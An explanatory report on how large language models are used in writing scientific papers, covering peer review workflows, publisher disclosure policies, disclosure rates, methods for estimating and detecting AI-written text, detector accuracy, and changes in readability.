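# AI-generated text in scientific papers: its effect on English, paper quality and peer review

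## How a scientific paper is written, screened and reviewed

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on text, that can write, rewrite and translate. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought them to the general public. Researchers in most fields now use them on their papers, for tasks ranging from fixing a verb to writing an entire manuscript. They have an obvious appeal for scientists who write in English as a second or third language. The worry is for journals, conferences and online archives, which depend on a limited number of people to read submissions. Those people have long judged papers partly by the writing. The effect of LLMs on scientific papers therefore depends partly on how a paper reaches its readers and who does the work along the way.

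### From draft to decision

In an ordinary case, a doctoral student and a supervisor in materials engineering finish a set of experiments, the student writes the first draft, and the co-authors correct it. A university or a research grant pays their salaries. The journal pays them nothing for the article, and open-access journals, which anyone can read for free, often charge a publication fee that can reach several thousand dollars.

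If nobody on the team writes English easily, the next step is language editing. A colleague may do it as a favour, or the team may hire a commercial editing service. An LLM now does much of the same work, either free or for the price of a subscription.

Many authors then post the manuscript as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. In peer review, other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. The largest preprint server, arXiv, charges authors no fee. Its volunteer moderators check whether a submission is suitable to post, a much lighter test than peer review.

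Journal staff check the submission for missing files, missing ethics statements and copied text, increasingly with software. Springer Nature, one of the largest publishers, uses nearly 60 AI tools for screening, editorial evaluation and related work, according to Research Information's *Springer Nature expands use of AI across publishing workflows*. An editor then reads the abstract, and perhaps the introduction and figures, and decides whether to send the paper to reviewers. Rejection at this stage is called desk rejection. A few journals, including *Nature*, employ full-time professional editors. At most others, the editors are academics who do the work alongside their own research, for a modest fee or none.

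A paper that passes screening goes to two or three researchers who know the subject, though the editor may have to invite many more before enough agree. Reviewers are usually unpaid. They write reports and recommend an outcome, but the editor decides whether to reject the paper, accept it or ask for changes. A revised version often returns to the same reviewers. After acceptance, the publisher's copyeditors tidy the language. Cokyasar (2026) points out in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* that nobody can measure authors' grammar from published articles, because copyediting has already removed most of the errors.

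Authors usually send a rejected manuscript to another journal, where a new editor and new reviewers start again, so a single weak paper can use up several rounds of unpaid work. Computer science conferences run a compressed version of this process, with one deadline for all submissions. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, collected 19,525 papers submitted to one conference, the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

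### Writing as a brake and as a signal

Before ChatGPT, the body of an engineering article ran to about 6,500 words, by Cokyasar's count. Writing that much technical prose, with each claim tied to a result or a reference, could take experienced authors weeks, and those working in a foreign language even longer. A trivial finding took about as much work to write up as an important one, so it made sense to write up only what seemed worth the effort. Anyone who wanted to send journals a stream of weak papers had to write them or pay someone else to do it. The work involved limited the number of papers, although nobody had designed it to do so.

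It also kept the work authors put into producing a manuscript roughly in balance with the work editors and unpaid reviewers put into assessing it. If an LLM makes manuscripts easier to produce but no easier to assess, editors and reviewers take on the extra work.

Editors also treated clear prose as a sign of careful research. An editor with a few minutes for each manuscript cannot rerun an experiment, but can check whether terms keep their meaning throughout, whether the abstract matches the figures and whether the argument proceeds in a sensible order. Editors reasoned that authors who had taken care over these things had probably taken care over their measurements too. This inference was always rough, and it was unfair to careful scientists with weak English. It also depended on clear prose taking effort to write. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that tools that generate coherent text on demand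 may bypass intellectual work that the research community once treated as an indicator of rigorous effort.

### Four uses of a model

Much of the disagreement about AI in papers comes from using one phrase for very different practices. The mildest is grammar correction, in which an LLM fixes articles, verb endings and punctuation and should leave every claim unchanged. Rewriting goes further, because the LLM replaces the sentences in a paragraph the author has already finished. The new sentences may read better, but they may also change "may reduce" to "reduces". When an author supplies notes, a table of results or an outline and asks for a draft section, the output can contain background statements and references that the author never had in mind, and someone has to check each one. A model can also produce the whole paper, including the question, the analysis and the conclusions, while a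 person does little more than submit it.

Text is AI-assisted if a person wrote it and a model edited it, or if the two wrote it together. This includes text that a model has corrected or rewritten. Text is AI-generated if a model wrote all or most of it, as when a model writes a whole paper. When a model drafts text from an author's notes, the result can be either, depending on how much the author revises it.

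Publishers differ somewhat in how they classify uses of AI. *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from the publishers' trade association STM, lists nine categories of use. The mildest covers spelling and grammar tools applied to text that humans mainly wrote. Significant rewriting is in the same category as drafting text from a prompt, and translation has its own category. Under this scheme, an author who declares a heavy LLM rewrite as language editing has chosen the wrong category.

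An outsider cannot easily correct the error either. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) estimate the amount of AI text across large groups of papers, but they concede that their statistical method cannot separate polishing from substantive generation. Rules that treat the two differently therefore depend heavily on what authors choose to report.

### The rules in 2026

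Journals largely agree that AI tools cannot be authors. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found 97 journals with AI rules, all of which barred AI tools from authorship. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* found that 78 of 84 journals did the same, while the other six did not address the question. Journals agree less about AI-generated content. Of the 97 neurology journals, 77 allowed it, while only 22 of the 84 endocrinology journals did and 38 prohibited it.

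Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI. Chatbots cannot be authors, according to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, because they cannot vouch for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. Humans are responsible for everything submitted, including any plagiarism in AI-generated text or images. Authors should describe their use of AI in the cover letter and, where applicable, in the paper. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* adds that they should name the tool and its purpose. Failure to disclose AI use may sometimes count as misconduct.

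Elsevier, the largest publisher in Cokyasar's engineering sample, revised its generative AI policy in August. Zhang (2026) explains in *Updated generative AI policies for journals* that authors need not declare basic checks of spelling, grammar and punctuation, but must declare a tool that makes substantive changes to sentence structure, organisation or content. In a separate statement, they must name the tool, give its purpose and confirm that they reviewed the output and take full responsibility. Elsevier also expects authors to edit AI-assisted material until the manuscript reflects their own analysis.

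Springer Nature sorts uses of AI by risk. In *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), a summary dated August, language polishing is green (permitted), extensive copy editing or writing support is amber (permitted with human oversight and disclosure), and generating core research reasoning without disclosure is red (forbidden). The publisher's web page *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* also tells authors not to use AI to write entire manuscripts. An earlier version of the publisher's rules, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, exempted "AI assisted copy editing" from declaration, but the current guidance asks authors to declare it. The current guidance is still not quite consistent, since the green category describes disclosure as building trust, and only the answers further down the page explicitly call for it.

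The JAMA Network, which publishes the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and its sister journals, also revised its guidance in August, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). According to RheumNow, it now requires specific disclosure of AI use in the acknowledgments. IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, only encourages authors to be transparent, Physics World reports. In computer science, Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 leading conferences. The four societies behind most of those policies have changed them little since 2023, and none of the four specifies what details a disclosure must contain.

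*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common standard under which authors would disclose any AI use that substantively shapes or replaces human judgement, or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. A use meets this threshold if a reader or reviewer from the same discipline would reasonably need to know about it to understand how the authors did the work or to judge its reliability. Authors would describe such uses under 18 task headings. They would generally not need to disclose grammar correction and polishing, including the light editing that Springer Nature wants declared. Weaver and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers, for example, may regard language editing as substantive. Publishers were due to comment on the draft in a third consultation by the end of 2026, according to STM's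 *AI disclosure in research* (2026).

### How often authors disclose

Researchers have counted declarations of AI use both in the answers authors give when submitting a paper and in the papers themselves. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) covers answers given to the JAMA Network, and *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) covers those given to the British publisher BMJ Group. Among the studies that searched papers for statements, He and Bu covered all fields, Cokyasar covered engineering, and Mohapatra and Pruthi covered computer science. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* covers a smaller specialty.

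| Source | Papers examined | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals, September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals, April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
| He and Bu | 75,172 articles published since 2023 | 0.1% |
| Cokyasar | Engineering articles published in 2025, a random sample | 3.7% |
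| *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* | 2,046 empirical articles | 2.5% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026 | 64% |

The share of papers with an AI-use statement varies enormously, partly because of where authors are asked to disclose. In Cokyasar's 2025 sample, 7.0% of Elsevier articles carried a statement, compared with 1.3% of articles from all other publishers combined. Elsevier asks for a separate declaration, and ICLR, which had the highest rate of all, encouraged authors to describe AI use in its own section. He and Bu looked in the methods and acknowledgments, so they could have missed statements under a separate heading, and the papers they could download came disproportionately from open-access publishers.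 Their 0.1% is probably too low as a general figure. The rate they found also rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

Asking authors about AI use does not reveal all of it, however. The JAMA Network asked every author, yet AI use was declared for only 4.2% of manuscripts in the final month of the study. AlFayyad and colleagues compare their figure of 5.7% with surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers report using AI. That comparison overstates the gap, since surveys typically ask whether a person uses AI at all, while a declaration concerns one manuscript. Stronger evidence comes from the American Association for Cancer Research, which ran an AI detector on manuscripts submitted to its own journals, where disclosure is required. Such a detector is software that estimates from wording alone whether a model wrote or edited a text. Price (2025) reports in *AI Tool Detects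 LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* that the detector flagged 23% of abstracts from 2024, and that fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed their use of AI.

Disclosure rules do not seem to have discouraged AI use either. He and Bu classified 5,114 highly ranked journals and found that 3,556 required disclosure in January 2025, while only 27 banned AI outright. Estimated AI text grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. They did not know when each journal adopted its rules, so some policies may have been too new to affect the papers they counted.

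The disclosures that authors do make often have little substance. Of the ICLR disclosures, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper, but only 23% included a declaration of responsibility. One three-paragraph statement appeared word for word in 95 submissions. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that overlap in authorship did not explain the copies, and a detector classified the statement as AI-generated.

Many authors do not disclose that they used an LLM. Some may think it too minor to report. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate 21 tasks, and they rated editing for readability among the tasks that least needed disclosure and generating synthetic data as the one that most needed it. Other authors may fear the consequences. In the opinion paper *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, the Japanese obstetrician Matsubara (2026) observes that journals do not say how they weigh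 a disclosure, so an author may suspect that a polished manuscript will score lower if they disclose that an LLM helped polish it. Authors who declare that they used an LLM to translate can also reveal to reviewers that English is not their first language. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that conferences hide declarations of language support until the reviews are in.

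## How AI-written text is detected and how common it is

Few authors declare their use of LLMs, so researchers estimate how common it is from the wording of papers. LLMs use some words more often than people do and others less often, and these differences become detectable once enough authors use the same few models. Two statistical methods, excess vocabulary and mixture estimation, use the differences to estimate a percentage for a large collection of papers, without identifying any particular one. AI detectors assess each text separately.

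### Excess vocabulary

During the COVID-19 pandemic, statisticians estimated the death toll by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to words. They calculated what share of each year's abstracts contained a given word, using 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. They then projected the word's share in 2024 from its share in 2021 and 2022, leaving out 2023 because LLMs might already have affected it. The projection continued any rise at the same pace but held falling words at their 2022 level, so the method would, if anything, understate how far a word's actual use exceeded its expected use.

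Some rare words became much more common, such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected. Common words are more useful for estimating how many authors use LLMs. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected, which suggests that LLMs had processed at least 5.2% of all abstracts.

Vocabulary changes every year, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same comparison on earlier years. In 2021, 190 words appeared far more often than projected, and almost all of them were tied to a subject, usually the pandemic. In 2024, 454 words did, and almost all were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives. A new disease can explain a surge in "remdesivir", an antiviral drug, but is unlikely to explain a surge in "crucial" or "notably".

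Any single word misses most AI use, so they also counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. For a set of 291 rarer words, the share of such abstracts was 13.6 percentage points above the projection. For a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "particularly", it was 13.4 points above. The average, 13.5%, is their estimate for 2024. It is a lower bound because it misses LLM-edited abstracts that contain none of the words and those whose authors would have used one anyway.

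The lower bound on LLM use was about 20% in computational fields and 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together. It was about 20% for authors in China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 5% for those in Britain and Australia. For computational papers from China, it was 41%. Kobak and colleagues caution that the gap between countries may partly reflect editing skill, since native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting an LLM's odd word choices.

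### Mixture estimation

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human-written abstracts, in 20% of model-written ones and in 3% of this year's. If a is the share of this year's abstracts that a model wrote, then

(1 − a) × 1% + a × 20% = 3%

and a is 2/19, or about 10.5%. The excess-vocabulary method would register only the rise from 1% to 3% and conclude that a model had worked on at least 2% of the abstracts. The mixture estimate is five times higher because it uses an extra piece of information: how often models themselves use the word.

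Researchers have to generate AI-written text to learn how its wording differs from human writing. For *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took paragraphs from papers that predate ChatGPT, had an LLM reduce each one to an outline, and then had it write a new paragraph from the outline. This gave them human and LLM versions of much the same content. They counted how often each word appeared in the sentences of each version, then estimated the share of LLM-generated text in newer papers by finding the value that made those papers' wording most probable. Several of them had earlier used the method on referee reports.

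Tests of the method used mixtures of human and model text from 2022 in known proportions, from 0% to 25%, and its estimates of the model-written share came within 3.5 percentage points of the true figure. When an LLM only proofread abstracts, the estimate rose by about one point. The method therefore mostly detects heavier rewriting and drafting, but it does not distinguish between them.

Liang and colleagues analyzed 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024, taken from arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv and 15 journals in the *Nature* family. They estimated that in abstracts from September 2024, LLMs had substantially modified 22.5% of sentences in computer science, 18.0% in electrical engineering and systems science, 8.9% in the *Nature* journals and 7.7% in mathematics. The same calculation gave 2% to 3% for these groups in November 2022, before ChatGPT could have had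 any effect, so a few percentage points of each figure are error.

Two research groups applied mixture models to computer science abstracts from early 2024 to estimate how common AI-written text was. One group's estimate was 35% and the other's was 18%. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) take this difference as a sign that the method depends strongly on the models and prompts used to generate the sample text.

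### Trained classifiers

Developers of AI detectors usually train a neural network to tell human from machine writing, using many texts whose origin is known. Pangram, a commercial detector that many recent studies use, splits a document into segments and scores each one (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025). It then combines the scores into a label for the whole document. A version in use in September 2026 had three labels: fully human-written, AI-assisted and fully AI-generated. GPTZero, a competitor, relies on how predictable the word choices are and how much that predictability varies through the text.

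A detector can flag a human text as AI (a false positive) or pass an AI text as human (a false negative). Raising the score needed to flag a text reduces false positives but lets more AI text through. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution first decide what rate of false positives it can tolerate, perhaps 0.5%, then set each detector's threshold to match and compare how much AI text each one catches.

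### How common AI text has become

Papers as recent as October 2026 still quote Kobak and colleagues' 13.5% and Liang and colleagues' 22%. Both figures are for 2024, and AI use has grown greatly since then.

The newest estimate comes from Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2025 excess-vocabulary study. They examined the full text of 1,194,287 open-access biomedical papers, not just the abstracts, and corrected a weakness in the older calculation. In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against a projected 33% without LLMs. The older method would take the 17-point difference as the lower bound on AI use. But a third of abstracts would have contained the word anyway, so using an LLM on those could not raise the count. The 17 points came from the remaining 67%, so the lower bound should be 17/67, or 25%.

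They then enlarged the set of marker words until almost every paper contained at least one. Almost every LLM-edited paper must then contain one too, so the lower bound should be close to the true share. They estimated that AI was used in 31% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, more than double the earlier estimate for much the same literature, and in 68% in December 2025. Their estimate for full papers that month was 89%.

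Nine in ten papers showed signs of an LLM somewhere in the text, but the median text was about 5,000 words long, and one paragraph polished by an LLM could be enough for a paper to count. Among random 255-word passages from the same month, an estimated 68% from discussion sections showed such signs, compared with 32% from methods sections and 40% from anywhere in the paper.

The 89% estimate from Holzwarth and colleagues is also the highest of the recent estimates. *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (Siler, 2026) put the figure at 57% for 2025, using full papers from four publishers. Holzwarth and colleagues think Siler's method underestimates LLM use because it assumes that human and LLM writing never use marker words at the same rate. Their own method extends a straight-line trend from 2018–2022 to the end of 2025. They checked it on simulated papers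 in which human vocabulary did not drift, so the check confirms the arithmetic but does not test the straight-line assumption. Surveys offer some outside support. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents said they used LLMs for help with writing. It seems secure that LLMs now help write well over half of biomedical papers, but the 89% figure is less certain.

Other fields have fewer recent figures. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) uses the excess-vocabulary method on engineering abstracts. Its overall estimate for 2025 covers subfields ranging from 12.9% in geotechnical journals to 34.6% in construction journals. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applies both a mixture model and Pangram to computer science papers on arXiv. The figures below leave out review articles, which score even higher.

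| Source | Papers | What the figure measures | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | Minimum share of abstracts | – | 13.5% | – |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | Share of abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | Share of papers | 19% | 52% | 77% |
| Siler | Full papers, four publishers | Share of papers | 12% | 36% | 57% |
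| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts | Share of sentences | – | 22.5% (September) | – |
| Liang and colleagues | Mathematics abstracts | Share of sentences | – | 7.7% (September) | – |
| *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* | Computer science papers | Mixture estimate | 6.2% | – | 18.9% |
| *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* | Computer science papers | Share flagged by Pangram | 2.7% | – | 23.3% |
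| *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* | Civil and environmental engineering abstracts | Minimum share of abstracts | – | 15.3% | 26.9% |

The table's rows measure different things, so they cannot show that biomedical authors use LLMs more than computer scientists do. Studies that apply one method to several fields find the most LLM use in computer science. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked vocabulary in 2.5 million full papers from five disciplines and found the largest shifts in computer science and the smallest in mathematics, where formal notation leaves less text for an LLM to rewrite.

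Differences between countries remain large. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates for full papers in 2025 range from 28% for Britain to 82% for China and 85% for South Korea. The estimates average 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for the rest of the world. Siler also found more LLM-associated language at lower-ranked universities than at elite ones, and more at young for-profit publishers than at their competitors.

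All these figures lag behind what authors are doing now. A journal article published in December 2025 may have spent many months in review, so its wording reflects earlier tools and habits.

### Why a whole corpus is safer to judge than one paper

The invented word from the earlier example can help estimate how many abstracts a model wrote, but it can't reliably identify which ones. Suppose a model wrote about 105 of 1,000 abstracts. The word appears in 21 of those and in nine of the 895 that people wrote. A researcher who sees it in 30 abstracts can work back to the correct share, 10.5%. An editor who rejected all 30 would wrongly reject nine abstracts written by people and miss 84 written by the model.

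A real detector uses far more evidence than one word, but the same principle applies. Researchers studying a corpus can measure the false-positive rate on papers from before ChatGPT and subtract it, as Liang and colleagues could with their rate of 2% to 3%. This corrects the estimate for the corpus, but it doesn't clear an individual author whose paper was wrongly flagged.

Studying more papers does not remove errors that bias the estimate in one direction. One such error arises when people pick up the models' vocabulary. A scientist who reads "underscores" every day may start to write it unprompted, and the excess-vocabulary method would then count their papers as AI-assisted. Kobak and colleagues note early evidence of such borrowing in spoken English. They expect its effect to be much smaller and slower than that of direct editing by LLMs, but they cannot separate the two in their data.

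In March and April 2024, many authors learned that words such as "delve" were seen as signs of LLM use. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that the best-known of these words then began to appear less often in arXiv abstracts, while less well-known ones such as "significant" kept becoming more common. They think people continued to use LLMs but edited out the words they knew would be noticed.

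Newer models also use some of these words less. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models released between 2022 and 2025 rewrite 2,000 arXiv abstracts and suggest titles for them. The newer models had largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate", but often used "via" and "beyond" in titles, and both words became unusually common in real arXiv titles from 2025. A researcher who tracked only "delve" would wrongly conclude that AI use had collapsed. Longer word lists are more reliable. Bekkerman and colleagues tested 14,484 words and found 71 that rose and fell like "delve", compared with 796 that surged after 2022. Almost all of the 379 marker words that Holzwarth and colleagues used were still more frequent in 2025 than before LLMs. Because models' word choices change, mixture estimates also need fresh samples of model text.

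### How accurate detectors are now

In 2023, Liang and others showed that early detectors could mistake the writing of English learners for AI text. This is probably because some detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to choose common, predictable words. The bias was especially harmful in scientific publishing because it cast suspicion on the researchers with the most legitimate reason to seek help with their English.

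The best commercial detectors now wrongly flag human writing far less often. Jabarian and Imas tested three of them, and an older open-source model, on 1,992 human passages and matching texts from four LLMs. On medium and long passages, Pangram's rates of flagging human text and missing AI text were both close to zero. GPTZero and Originality.ai did somewhat worse, and the open-source model often did little better than chance. The human passages were news stories, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews, not scientific papers.

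Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on passages that predate ChatGPT, including 165 from scientific papers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the scientific passages, and Originality.ai flagged one. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 in *PNAS*, an American multidisciplinary journal, and it flagged one. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.11%, the upper end of their margin of error, Pangram would wrongly flag about 22 of 20,000 human-written conference submissions.

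It is less certain whether the bias against non-native writers has gone. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) describes Pangram 3.3, released in May 2026, as having a lower false-positive rate on non-native English. But Epoch AI chose well-known writers, and Nakajima and Mizuno sorted their abstracts by discipline, so neither test compares native with non-native authors.

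Detectors now fail mainly by missing AI text. When Epoch AI gave LLMs five passages by a scientist and asked them to write another in the same style, Pangram and GPTZero each missed about a quarter of the AI-written passages. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite *PNAS* abstracts, using an outline as an intermediate step. Pangram classified 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the newest model tested, from Meta.

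New models cause much of this trouble. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, which caught nearly all rewrites by the LLM version they were trained on. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions still caught at least 85% of rewrites by most new ones, but they caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's and 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. Running 23 specialised detectors together solved that problem but flagged about one in eight human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged fewer than 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Any accuracy figure therefore applies only to particular versions of the detector and the LLM, and Pangram retired the version of its detector used in this test within weeks.

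Edited text is also hard to classify, because the right answer is often unclear. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but when an LLM had lightly refined abstracts from that period, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. These flags correctly indicate that an LLM was used on the text, but an editor who takes them to mean that a machine wrote the paper would be badly misled. The same study found that "humanizer" software, which rewrites AI text to disguise it, hid more than 96% of fully rewritten abstracts from the detectors. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust against one such tool.

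Intermediate verdicts are also the least dependable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on essays that predate ChatGPT, but much higher rates for Pangram when "mixed" verdicts count as AI. Good detectors can also disagree. In the newspaper study, GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled as AI. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the product's scope, so its makers do not claim that it can judge a paper written in Korean and translated by an LLM.

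Some conference organisers act on detector results anyway. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran the detector Pangram on every submission to its position paper track. Nakajima and Mizuno report that the conference rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, without review.

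## What AI assistance has done to the prose

Nearly all authors who disclosed AI use at ICLR 2026 said they had used it for editing. Better English can mean fewer mistakes, easier reading, more exact statements of the findings, or a style distinct from that of other papers in the field. Editing by an LLM can improve one of these and harm another. For example, an edit that corrects a verb may also delete a "perhaps", which makes the statement of a finding less exact.

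### Grammatical errors

Few researchers have counted the errors in real papers. Copyeditors correct most of them in published articles, but preprints usually appear without copyediting. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists*, ran the writing checker Grammarly on 1,869 arXiv abstracts by 501 first authors, posted between January 2020 and May 2023. The average abstract had 158 words and 8.4 writing issues.

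One study compared each author's abstracts from before and after ChatGPT's release. It then compared the change among authors working in non-English-speaking countries with the change among those in English-speaking ones, which removes any trend that affected both groups equally. Relative to authors in English-speaking countries, those elsewhere had about one fewer issue per abstract after the release, and their overall Grammarly score, out of 100, rose by about one point.

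An improvement of one issue in eight is small, but it is an average over all authors in the non-English-speaking group. Many of them had probably not tried ChatGPT, since the data end six months after its release. The study also left out Russia and all of Asia, where formal access to ChatGPT was uncertain, and so missed China and South Korea, where LLM use is now heaviest. The effect on errors could be much larger today. Grammarly's count is only a rough measure of errors, because the software flags whatever its makers regard as a writing issue.

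### What the Flesch score measures

Most studies of readability use Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that Rudolf Flesch published in 1948:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores about 51, while one with 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores about 21. The longer words account for 25 points of that drop and the longer sentences for five. A minor change in vocabulary can therefore change the score substantially. Replacing "use" with "utilize" once in every 20-word sentence adds 0.1 syllables per word and lowers the score by more than eight points.

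A score of 100 corresponds to the reading level of a child of 10 or 11, and a score between 0 and 30 corresponds to that of a college graduate. The scale has no lower limit, so dense academic prose can score below zero.

The formula counts only words, sentences and syllables. Shuffling the words inside every sentence of a paper would not change its score, and neither bad grammar nor a conclusion that contradicts the results is penalised. Necessary technical terms are penalised if they are long. "Immunohistochemistry" has eight syllables, and the formula penalises it as heavily in a pathology journal as in a newspaper. Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues (2017), in *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time*, add that readability formulas overlook the complexity of ideas and the coherence of a text, and that rewriting a text just to raise its score does not necessarily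 make it easier to understand.

Researchers also disagree about whether a low score is good or bad. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, multiply the score by −1, call the result "writing complexity" and treat it as a rough sign of merit in preprints written without an LLM. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same conversion for US grant proposals. *More Versus Better* (2026), a report on submissions to the management journal *Organization Science*, treats a falling score as a sign of worse writing. All three found lower scores where LLM use was higher or had grown. The formula doesn't measure whether a longer word is more exact, so the score alone can't show which interpretation is right.

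### A decline that began long before ChatGPT

By this measure, scientific prose was getting harder to read for decades before LLMs existed. Plavén-Sigray and colleagues scored 709,577 abstracts published between 1881 and 2015 in 123 journals, mostly in biology and medicine. The share scoring below zero, where lower scores mean harder text, rose from 14% in 1960 to 22% in 2015. Only two of the journals became clearly easier to read.

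The growing number of co-authors could not explain the whole trend. Papers with more authors did score lower, but scores fell over time whatever the number of authors. The trend was partly explained by the spread of general scientific jargon, words such as "furthermore" and "novel" that scientists in any field use but other people mostly don't. More specialised subjects would not account for the spread of these words, so specialisation can't be the only reason scientific language became harder.

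*Evaluation by Citation* compared abstracts from 1960–1974 with abstracts from 1990–2004 in nine sets of articles from journals including *Nature*, *Science* and *Psychological Review*. The later abstracts were harder to read in every set except research articles in *The Lancet*.

Any study of LLMs and readability therefore has to show a change after 2022 that goes beyond the old trend. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, examined the abstracts of 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024 and found a gradual decline in readability that accelerated after 2023. In four scientific fields, abstracts containing many AI-associated words also had Flesch scores roughly 25% to 50% lower than abstracts containing few. That comparison is partly circular, because the words they took as signs of AI include long ones such as "groundbreaking", "intricacies" and "meticulous",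 which lower an abstract's score whoever wrote it.

Ophthalmology offers a cleaner test because its abstracts had been getting slightly easier to read. *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023* (Neubauer, Bartz-Schmidt and Gelisken, 2026) scored 198,201 abstracts published since 2000 for readability. A statistical procedure that did not use ChatGPT's release date placed the change in trend at October 2023. Until then, scores had risen by 0.008 points a month, or about two points in almost 24 years. Afterwards they fell by 0.222 points a month, which wiped out that gain within a year.

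The drop was nearly as steep among the 6,418 authors who published both before and after October 2023, so an influx of new authors cannot explain it. Sentences kept getting shorter, so the whole drop came from longer words.

The most recent figures come from *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026), which covers 638,937 abstracts posted up to April 2026. They come from three areas of arXiv (artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology) and from the medical preprint server medRxiv. In all four groups, readability began to fall or fell faster after November 2022, with the smallest shift in medicine. Longer words accounted for 80% to 94% of the change in a related score, expressed as a US school grade, on arXiv and 54% on medRxiv.

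Sentence structure changed too, though studies disagree about how. Hubarava and Ineichen found that phrases had become less deeply nested inside one another. Authors also seem to put more description in front of nouns, writing "network stability" rather than "the stability of the network". *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports harder words and simpler syntax from 2024, in 21.36 million abstracts. Neubauer and colleagues, however, counted more verbs per sentence in ophthalmology and concluded that syntax there had become more complex. The result seems to depend on the field and on what researchers count.

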